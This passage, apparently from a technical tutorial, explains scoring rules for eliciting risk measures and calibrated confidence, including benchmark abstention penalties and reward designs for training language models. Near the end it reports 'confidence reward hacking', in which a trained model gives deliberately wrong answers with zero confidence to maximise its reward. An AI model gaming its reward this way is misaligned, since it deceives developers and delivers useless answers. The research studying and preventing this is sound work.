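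Regulators also *backtest* the banks' models, comparing past risk forecasts with what happened. Gneiting had shown that expected shortfall is not elicitable, and many people concluded that nobody could backtest it. The mathematician Paul Embrechts argued in the magazine Risk that the committee should keep value at risk for this reason (*Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*). The committee decided to set capital by expected shortfall but keep backtesting value at risk. Carver pointed out in *Back-testing expected shortfall* that such a test leaves out the tail, which was the main reason for switching to expected shortfall.

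Acerbi and Szekely replied that elicitability is about choosing between models, whereas a regulator has to accept or reject one model at a time. Although value at risk is elicitable, regulators backtest it by counting the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast, not by using a pinball loss. At the 99% level, they expect 2.5 such days in 250 trading days. In 2013, Ziegel had similarly accepted that one can backtest a method for estimating expected shortfall, but warned against using the test statistic to decide which of two methods is better.

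Acerbi and Szekely designed three backtests of expected shortfall to show that such tests were possible. One takes the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast 97.5% quantile and divides each of these losses by the forecast expected shortfall. It then adds up the ratios and divides the sum by the expected number of such days, which is 6.25 in 250. If the forecasts are right, the result is 1 on average. Rejecting the model when the result is above about 1.7 gives a false alarm rate of 5 percent for most of the distributions they tried.

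In one simulation with heavy-tailed losses, the true losses were 22 percent larger than the model predicted. This test detected the problem in 51.8 percent of trials, compared with 37.4 percent for the usual count at the 99% level. Both tests rarely detected the error when the model had the right variance but too light a tail. When the true distribution had three degrees of freedom and the model assumed ten, they detected the error in 8.6 and 7.4 percent of trials, respectively, at a false alarm rate of 4.4 percent. Another test, which checks the whole predicted distribution, detected it in 31.4 percent.

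Kou and Peng objected that the tests check the predicted tail or the whole distribution, so a model can fail them even if its forecast of expected shortfall is right. Acerbi and Szekely later adopted a stricter definition themselves. In *General properties of backtestable statistics* (2017), a backtest may use only the reported feature and the outcome. Its expected value must be zero when the report is true and must always move in the same direction as the report rises. Such a backtest is close to an oriented identification function, and the definition rules out backtests of the variance and expected shortfall.

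Much of the dispute was therefore about what a backtest may use. If the bank reports both v and e, the regulator can check whether losses exceed v in the right share of cases and whether L(v, y) averages e. A small error in v has little effect on the second check, because the expected value of L is lowest at the true quantile. Under belief B, for example, reporting v = 0 instead of 10 raises the expected value of L only from 208 to 210. An error in v can make e look too low but never too high, so a bank can't use a wrong v to hide an understated e. A later article in Risk, *Backtesting expected shortfall*, similarly concluded that no rigorous backtest can exist but that a good approximation might be enough.

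Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018), in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, devised two tests for banks that report only expected shortfall, both based on a joint regression for the quantile and expected shortfall. Elicitability remains useful for comparing and ranking forecasts, as *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) notes, and the joint score allows this for forecasts of the quantile and expected shortfall together.

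### How heavy is the tail?

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no loss elicits features of the tail itself, such as the largest possible damage or how quickly the probability of damage above x falls as x grows. They also prove that adding more numbers to the report generally doesn't help.

If the probability of damage above x falls like 1/x³ under one belief and like 1/x² under another, the 1/x² part dominates any mixture of the two once x is large enough, however small its share. The mixture's tail is therefore as heavy as the heavier of the two. Similarly, the largest possible damage under a mixture is the larger of the two beliefs' maximums. Brehmer and Strokorb call a feature a *max-functional* if its value under every mixture of two beliefs is the larger of its values under the two.

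A max-functional passes the mixture test but cannot be elicited, for the same reason as the shortest prediction interval. If its value is 1 for belief p and 2 for belief q, mixing a tiny share of q into p raises the value to 2. But the mixing hardly changes the expected losses, so reporting 1 still has a lower expected loss than reporting 2.

Reporting several numbers leads to the same difficulty. If two beliefs differ in only one of these numbers, gradually mixing one belief into the other changes that number continuously and leaves the rest fixed. A max-functional stays at the larger of its two original values throughout, so it cannot depend on that number. Repeating this argument for each number shows that the max-functional is constant in the interior of the set of possible reports. Brehmer and Strokorb conclude that its elicitation complexity is infinite if, for example, the max-functional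 has no upper limit. They assume that each number is elicitable by itself and changes continuously as beliefs are mixed, but they expect that a more technical proof could relax the first assumption.

Even rewarding a report of the whole distribution does little to prevent errors in the tail. Under any proper score with finite expectations, a report with far too heavy a tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. Scores that put extra weight on the tail have the same problem.

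Under the continuous ranked probability score, the penalty for ignoring a rare disaster can be very small. Suppose the damage is 1,000,000 with probability one in a million, and otherwise 0. A forecaster who is certain of 0 underestimates the expected damage by 1, but their expected loss increases by only one millionth. This is the squared error in the probability, 10⁻¹², times the million units of damage over which the error applies.

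The theorem does not rule out eliciting a quantile at a fixed level, or expected shortfall together with its quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people often need these quantities in the end, and use the heaviness of the tail mainly to extrapolate to them. The theorem also assumes that any mixture of possible beliefs is a possible belief. This assumption fails if the probability of damage above x is known to be exactly x⁻ᵏ for every x above 1, with only k unknown. Because the shape of the tail is then assumed, the median determines k, and a reward can elicit k by eliciting the median.

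### Asking an AI system about rare, severe harm

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to estimate the damage its actions could do before it is allowed to carry them out. No reward makes it optimal to answer "What is the worst that could happen?" truthfully if the possible beliefs are at all varied. These questions are better:

- How likely is it that the damage will exceed a million dollars?
- What amount will the damage exceed in only 1 of 100 such cases?
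- What is that amount, and what is the average damage in the worst 1 of 100 cases?

A strictly proper score elicits the probability of exceeding a threshold, a pinball loss elicits a quantile, and a joint score elicits a quantile together with its expected shortfall. Asking for the probabilities of exceeding several thresholds gives a rough picture of the tail. If the system may report only one number, and that number must reflect how severe the worst cases are, an expectile is the natural choice.

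For rare events, the choice between valid rewards matters a great deal. If an event has probability 1 in 1,000 and the system reports 1 in 10,000, its expected Brier loss rises by less than a millionth. Its expected logarithmic loss rises by 0.0014, more than 1,000 times as much. A system that learns from limited data could easily miss the difference in Brier loss.

The more serious limit is how few outcomes exceed the quantile. At the 99% level, only about 1 in 100 does, and 37% of batches of 100 outcomes contain none. Estimating the share of outcomes above a report to within about 10% of that share's true value takes roughly 100 such outcomes. This requires 10,000 cases at the 99% level, and 100 million for a one-in-a-million harm.

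Expected shortfall needs at least as much data, because the sizes of the extreme outcomes matter as well as their number. Under belief B, damage of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of never occurring in 100 cases. L(10, y) would then be 10 every time, so an expected shortfall of 10 would look right even though the true value is 208.

Forecasting models are often trained on less extreme quantities. Toto 2.0, for example, predicts no quantile above 90%. About 100 of 1,000 outcomes lie above the 90% quantile, compared with about one above the 99.9% quantile.

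A reward can also give more weight to low probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained with different proper rewards for event probabilities. One reward, Beta(2, 8), puts the most weight on probabilities around 1 in 8 under the usual definition of this family. The test used 965 held-out questions, with five sampled forecasts for each. Training with Beta(2, 8) improved the Brier score over the untrained model, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. However, the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. These results are averages over all questions, so they don't show which reward is best for rare events. The models also generated different amounts of text during training, which may also have affected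 their scores.

When the harm is an AI system's own misbehaviour, developers may be able to estimate the risk before it occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures each query's probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, which is possible even if the behaviour never appears. In a deployment with a million queries, the risk depends on the one-in-a-million query, which a small evaluation is unlikely to include. The method transforms the probabilities into scores, fits a straight line relating the highest score quantiles to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extends the line to the size of the deployment. Its forecasts were frequently accurate, though the evaluation set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

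The straight line is an assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory supports this assumption under fairly general conditions, but Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem suggests why average scores on the evaluation queries are a poor way to check it. Two distributions can look almost identical on those queries but differ widely at the one-in-a-million level.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that their risk scores on a small set of tasks better predict the highest risk score among a much larger number of deployment tasks. In a password game, the risk score is based on the probability that the model reveals the password. In a gridworld, a simple simulated environment, it is the agent's expected regret.

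The highest of n scores is an easier target than the highest possible score. If the tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, the median of the highest score is about the 1 − 0.69/n quantile of a single score. For a million tasks, a score that high occurs on about 7 tasks in 10 million. A reward can elicit this quantile in principle, but a small set of scored tasks will almost never contain a score above it, so the forecast has to rely on extrapolation.

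## Choices, thresholds and declining to answer

Many reports are choices from a short list: one of four answers, a risk level of low, medium or high, or "I don't know". Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out when a reward can elicit answers to such multiple-choice questions. If there are finitely many outcomes, it depends on the geometry of how the answers divide up the space of possible beliefs.

Suppose the outcome is A, B or C, so that each belief is a point on a triangle whose corners are certainties. The expected reward of an option r is

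P(A)S(r, A) + P(B)S(r, B) + P(C)S(r, C).

Two options tie where these sums are equal. This is one linear equation, so a straight line separates the beliefs that favour one option from those that favour the other. On the line, both options count as correct reports.

The regions must also form a *power diagram*. In such a diagram, each option has a point x, called its centre, and a number w, called its weight. The option's region is the set of beliefs p for which |p − x|² − w is no larger than it is for any other option. If all the weights are equal, each belief belongs to the option with the nearest centre. Raising an option's weight enlarges its region.

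This is because the expression expands to |p|² − 2p·x + |x|² − w. Since |p|² is the same for every option, the option with the smallest value is the one with the largest 2p·x − |x|² + w. This is linear in p, so it is the expected value of a reward equal to twice the centre's coordinate for the outcome that occurs, minus |x|², plus w. Conversely, every reward produces a power diagram, in which the coordinates of each option's centre are half its rewards for A, B and C, and its weight is |x|².

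The question "Which outcome is most likely?" fits this pattern. The centres are the three corners, the weights are equal, and the regions are those in the left-hand triangle.

```
          C                             C
         / \                           / \
        /   \                         /   \
       /     \                       /     \
      / say C \                     / say C \
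     /`.     .'\                   /---------\
    /   `. .'   \                 /     |     \
   /      |      \               /      |      \
  / say A | say B \             / say A | say B \
 /        |        \           /        |        \
A---------+---------B         A---------+---------B
```

The question in the right-hand triangle sounds just as reasonable. It asks for C if C's probability is at least one half, and otherwise for the more likely of A and B. Its regions are convex and have straight boundaries, but no reward elicits it. A reward that did would have to make C and A tie where P(C) = 1/2, so C's expected reward minus A's would be k(P(C) − 1/2) for some positive k. Likewise, C's expected reward minus B's would be m(P(C) − 1/2) for some positive m. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives A's expected reward minus B's, which is (m − k)(P(C) − 1/2). This never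 changes sign below the horizontal line, so the choice between A and B there cannot depend on which is more likely. In an abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, Lambert accordingly calls the power diagram condition stronger than convexity. Asking two separate questions, each with its own reward, solves the problem.

The question "Is my variance high or low?" fails even the mixture test, because mixing two low-variance beliefs with different means can produce a high-variance belief. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) shows that the question becomes elicitable if the reward can use two independent outcomes, y and z, from the same distribution. On average, (y − z)²/2 equals the variance, so the reward can be (y − z)²/2 − c for "high" and zero for "low", where c is the cut-off.

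Ordered categories can be elicited if the loss reflects how bad each mistake is. In an example from Finocchiaro and colleagues, there are three reports and three outcomes, which we can call low, medium and high. Understating the outcome gives a loss of 3 if the report is one level off and 5 if it is two levels off, while overstating it gives losses of 1 and 3. The best report is "low" if 3P(low) − P(medium) is at least 2, and "high" if 5P(low) + 4P(medium) is at most 3. Otherwise it is "medium". Someone who gives low, medium and high probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 should therefore report "medium", although low is the most likely outcome.

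For a yes-or-no event, the triangle shrinks to the line of probabilities from 0 to 1, and the regions are intervals, which can have any cut points. A reward can elicit whether the probability is below 20 percent, between 20 and 60, or above 60 by giving 0 for the first option, y − 0.2 for the second and (y − 0.2) + (y − 0.6) for the third, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Each added term is a bet with a positive expected value exactly when the probability exceeds its cut point.

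### When declining pays

The same kind of bet can give a language model a reason to say "I don't know". Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer is right with probability q, the expected score for giving it is

q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5 and 9 points when t = 0.9.

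| Probability of being right | Expected score, t = 0 | Expected score, t = 0.5 | Expected score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A model that is 70 percent sure should therefore answer at the first two thresholds and decline at the third. Giving t points for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one leads to the same choices, because these scores are just the earlier ones shifted and rescaled.

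With three possible answers and t above one half, the beliefs for which answering is best form a small triangle in each corner of the space of beliefs, and declining is best everywhere else. The model has to name its answer for this to work, because "I am confident" by itself fails the mixture test, as the entropy does.

When t = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so a model that maximises its score answers every question, whether it is 1 percent or 99 percent sure. We therefore can't infer its confidence from whether it answers.

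### Accuracy and guessing

Most tests of language models work this way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They trace the falsehoods first to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers choose between models largely by accuracy, which gives no credit for declining.

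Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so bluffing may still score higher than saying "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a revised version of the argument. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini is better by accuracy, but if a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini scores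 −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. A model that always declined would beat both. Under instructions that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, by 21.8 to 20.2 percent.

Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an *open rubric*, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. A single model can adapt to any stated penalty, but when the penalty is unstated, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does can each be best under some penalty. National exams such as India's JEE have long told students how many marks they lose for a wrong answer.

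Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four models, all since superseded. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows average SimpleQA scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, rubric unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
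|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. Adding the penalty to the score reverses that choice, even if the models don't know about the penalty. Telling them about it raises their scores further, most of all for Grok 4 without the safeguard. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they answered too often even when they knew the penalty.

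This experiment shows which models a leaderboard favours. It doesn't show how much hallucination comes from developers pursuing accuracy, since it involved no training.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their proposal. Users rarely state a threshold, so tests with open rubrics are less like ordinary use. The right threshold also depends on the stakes, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. A scale of right, wrong and declined has no place for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

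Penalties also make grading errors more serious. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an answer marked wrong may be valid but missing from the list of accepted answers. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects one right answer in ten. With t = 0.9, answering has an expected score of zero even for a model that is always right, so the reward gives it no incentive to answer.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

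*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is the best-known current benchmark with such a penalty. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which implies a threshold of 0.5. Anthropic has used the same "net score" in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

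When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the *AA-Omniscience Index*, 57 percent. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that its net score was 20, behind 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 26 for Claude Opus 4.7. With 57 percent accuracy, a net score of 20 means that GPT-5.5 got about 37 percent of the questions wrong and declined very few.

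The company replaced the test with a harder version in October 2026, so newer scores are not directly comparable with older ones. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79 percent accuracy. It therefore got about 12 percent of the questions wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 9 percent.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8 percent. Taken alone, this measure rewards declining, since a model that declines every question is guaranteed a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2's rate works out to about 57 percent because it had few questions left to decline.

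When such a rate becomes part of an overall score, no fixed threshold describes the incentive to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10 percent of the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 declined gets 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points from these two parts. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, and its total falls to 8 + 2 = 10. Under a reward that scores each question separately, with 1 for a right answer and less for declining, the same change would raise the total.

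### From thresholds to a stated confidence

A single threshold reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. A reward can elicit the confidence itself by using all the thresholds at once. The model states an answer and a confidence c. For each threshold t, the model is scored as answering if c is at least t and as declining otherwise. The reward is the average of these scores, weighted by u(t).

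It is easiest to use the version in which declining earns t, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

q ∫ u(t) dt + ∫ t·u(t) dt,

where the first integral runs from 0 to c and the second from c to 1. The derivative with respect to c is u(c)(q − c). If every threshold has positive weight, this is positive below q and negative above it, so the best report is c = q and the reward is strictly proper. Put differently, raising c past a threshold t gives up a certain t points for a probability q of getting 1, which is worthwhile only if q is greater than t.

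Every threshold needs some weight. If only 0.5 and 0.9 have weight, a model that is 70 percent sure does equally well reporting any c from 0.5 up to 0.9.

With equal weights, the reward is c + (1 − c²)/2 for a right answer and (1 − c²)/2 for a wrong one. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is the Brier reward, which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, plus one point for a right answer. If the answer is right with probability q = 0.7, the expected value is 0.49 at c = 0.7, compared with 0.45 at c = 0.5 and 0.40 at c = 1. An honest report earns q² on average, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

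Averaging the version with penalties also gives a strictly proper reward, but a wrong answer stated with certainty then receives an infinite loss. The penalties in this version grow without limit as t approaches 1, which amounts to giving high thresholds more weight.

### Training on the averaged reward

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

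Wu and colleagues first followed Kalai and colleagues' proposal directly. For each problem they drew a threshold at random, stated it in the prompt and applied the corresponding penalty, but the trained model declined about as often at low thresholds as at high ones. It declined too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty, yet it still gave some wrong answers at t = 1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The unlimited penalties may have made this worse. The larger models in the *Nature* experiment did decline more as the stated threshold rose, so the failure may be specific to this training method or to small models.

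They then had the model state its confidence and rewarded it with the average over thresholds. One version weighted all thresholds equally. Another put most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, using the weight 1/(t(1 − t)) between two cut-offs, which gives a logarithmic score. They also tried using the *critic*, a network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict its reward. Because the critic is trained with squared error to predict a reward for being right, its prediction serves as an estimate of the probability that the model is right.

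The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.291 | 0.632 | 0.715 |
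| Trained on right or wrong only | 0.361 | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Averaged reward, equal weights | 0.395 | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Averaged reward, extreme thresholds | 0.364 | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| Critic's prediction | 0.387 | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.680 | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The averaged reward cut calibration error by more than two thirds compared with training on right or wrong alone, without hurting accuracy, though on 100 problems accuracy differences of a few points could be chance. The small model's stated confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5's did, but only the small model had been trained to state its confidence on such problems. The critic had the lowest calibration error of all, and it didn't require the model to state any confidence.

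The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, the model trained with equal weights got 5.8 percent of answers right. Training raised its discrimination from 0.561 to 0.704 and lowered its calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459, which is still a large gap of 46 points between confidence and accuracy. That error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but higher than Grok 4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098, though Wu and colleagues describe it as on a par with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The critic did worse, with a calibration error of 0.665.

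Wu and colleagues also had the model state a confidence for each step of its solution, although the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. They combined the step confidences into one overall confidence by either multiplying them or taking the lowest. Neither method elicits the individual confidences, because the reward gives the model no reason to report each one honestly. With multiplication, ten steps at 80 percent earn about the same reward as nine at 100 percent and one at 11 percent. With the minimum, only the lowest confidence affects the reward. Even so, the step confidences became more informative after training. Their discrimination, measured with GPT-5 judging the individual steps, rose from 0.617 to 0.741 with multiplication and 0.788 with the minimum.

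## Confidence in an answer: training language models

A language model's *confidence* in its best answer is the highest probability it gives to any answer. No reward elicits this number alone. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Both models have a confidence of 0.6, but the even mixture of their beliefs has a confidence of 0.5, so confidence fails the mixture test.

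The problem disappears when the model must also name its answer, because the two reports are then "A, 0.6" and "B, 0.6". Frongillo and Kash point out that the confidence is one minus the lowest expected loss any answer can achieve, so their general construction elicits it together with the answer. The construction also covers numerical answers that count as right within a fixed tolerance, although in that case no finite list of numbers with an identification function determines the confidence.

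In training, a grader usually marks the answer right or wrong. The reward is then f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence.

### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed one such pair of functions in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They call their method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model earns one point for a right answer and loses the squared error of its confidence:

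- f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer;
- g(c) = −c² for a wrong one.

This is the same reward that Wu and colleagues obtained by averaging over thresholds with equal weights.

If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The best report therefore gives the most likely answer, with that answer's true probability p as the confidence, and earns p². Suppose three candidate answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With honest confidence, they earn 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Giving the first answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns only 0.25 − (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.09.

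The RLCR reward is a special case of the construction for best expected losses, in which the reporter states a prediction and its expected loss b and receives the combined loss H(b) + h(b)(L − b). Here L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and b = 1 − c is the stated probability of being wrong. Choosing h(b) = 2(1 − b) gives H(b) = 2b − b², and the combined loss becomes

2b − b² + 2(1 − b)(L − b) = b² + 2(1 − b)L.

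The loss is b², or (1 − c)², for a right answer and b² + 2 − 2b, or 1 + c², for a wrong one. Subtracting the loss from 1 gives f(c) and g(c) respectively. Here h is the amount by which a right answer earns more than a wrong one given with the same confidence. For RLCR, h is 2c.

### Training results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model had to write out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in the answer.

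For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for right answers only. They also trained a second model as a classifier to judge the first model's answers. The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and average results across six unfamiliar datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error |
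|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error, and the small difference in accuracy was well within the margin of error. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR was still the best of the four, but its average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy was large.

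The calibration error also varied a lot around the average. It was only 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got 12 percent right. On CommonsenseQA it was 0.30 with 91 percent accuracy, so the model must have been mostly underconfident. The model trained only on right answers had an error of 0.09 on that dataset, because it was nearly certain of everything and nearly all its answers there happened to be right.

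Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model rewarded only for right answers to write the same kind of analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with a single-threshold reward, which gave half a point for declining to answer, left an error of 0.31.

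RLCR also cut the calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. On datasets unlike the training problems, the error was 0.25.

In the more recent *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics problems and found less favourable results for RLCR. Compared with training on right answers only, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was between 0.20 and 0.28. The proof that honest confidence does not lower accuracy applies to the best possible policy, and these models may not have reached it.

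In Lee and Lee's own method, the model gives a second confidence, r, in the reasoning that led to its answer. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a multiple of (c − r)² if the answer is right, or minus a multiple of r² if it is wrong. The Llama model recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, and calibration errors on unfamiliar tasks fell to between 0.16 and 0.19.

However, this reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have the same weight λ, the best r is pc, and the best answer confidence is p/(1 + λp(1 − p)), which is below p unless the model is certain. With λ = 1, a model that is 50 percent sure does best to report 40 percent. Lee and Lee found that RLCR models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so the incentive to report lower confidence may explain part of the improvement.

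### When a wrong answer pays

A strictly proper reward for confidence can favor deliberate errors if it is the only reward. Under the Brier score alone, a model that gives its best answer and honestly reports its probability p that the answer is correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is negative unless the model is certain. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong, with a confidence of 0, its reward is exactly 0. Such a model is perfectly calibrated but useless, because the Brier score encourages honest confidence in whichever answer the model gives without encouraging it to give a good one.

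The extra point for a right answer removes the incentive to make a deliberate error only if the confidence term does not outweigh that point. The table shows the expected reward for giving the best answer with honest confidence. For comparison, a deliberate error with confidence 0 earns 0 under all four rewards.

| Probability that the best answer is right | Brier alone | One point plus Brier (RLCR) | One point plus doubled Brier | One point plus logarithmic score |
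|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With a doubled Brier term, a model that is less than 50 percent sure of its answer gets a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong one. With the logarithmic score, this happens below about 65 percent.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards exclude it. For smooth f and g, there are three conditions:

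- c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0 for every c between 0 and 1.
- As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The first two conditions make honest confidence a best report. It is the only best report if f always rises and g always falls.

The third condition ensures that giving a better answer never lowers the expected reward. An honest model whose answer is right with probability p has an expected reward of p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). The slope of this expression is f(p) − g(p), because the other terms cancel by the first condition. By the second condition, f − g is smallest near 0, so if it is not negative there, it is not negative anywhere. If it is negative there, the expected reward at first falls as p rises, and a model with little chance of being right can increase its expected reward by reducing that chance to zero.

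The difference f(c) − g(c) is the function h from the general construction, with b = 1 − c. The third condition is a slightly weaker form of the requirement that h be positive, and the second condition makes h non-increasing in b.

If the Brier term has weight k, the difference at c = 0 is 1 − k, so k can be at most 1, which is the value RLCR uses. Damani and colleagues had already derived this limit for rewards that add a constant bonus for right answers. They also showed that no finite bonus is enough for the logarithmic score, because the difference between its two losses grows without bound as the confidence approaches 0.

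In practice, setting a minimum confidence solves the problem. Tan and colleagues set it at 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. A bonus of ln 202 (about 5.3) times the weight of the logarithmic term is then enough.

They also prove that rewards satisfying the three conditions are exactly the weighted averages of Kalai and colleagues' threshold rewards, apart from added constants that may give right answers a fixed bonus. So adding a bonus to a proper score and averaging over thresholds give the same family of rewards.

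A designer may want the model to give up on questions it has little chance of answering correctly. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold t and subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. With the RLCR reward, an honest attempt then earns (p − t)² and a deliberate error with confidence 0 earns t². The model therefore earns more by giving up whenever p is below 2t, not only when p is below t, as they suggest. To make the model give up below 20 percent, a designer would set t to 0.1.

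### Deliberate errors in trained models

Damani and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with a toy task. The model saw up to five past draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with one point plus the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer on nearly every question, and its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. With the RLCR reward, it made real predictions, of which 34.4 percent were right, and its calibration error was 0.02.

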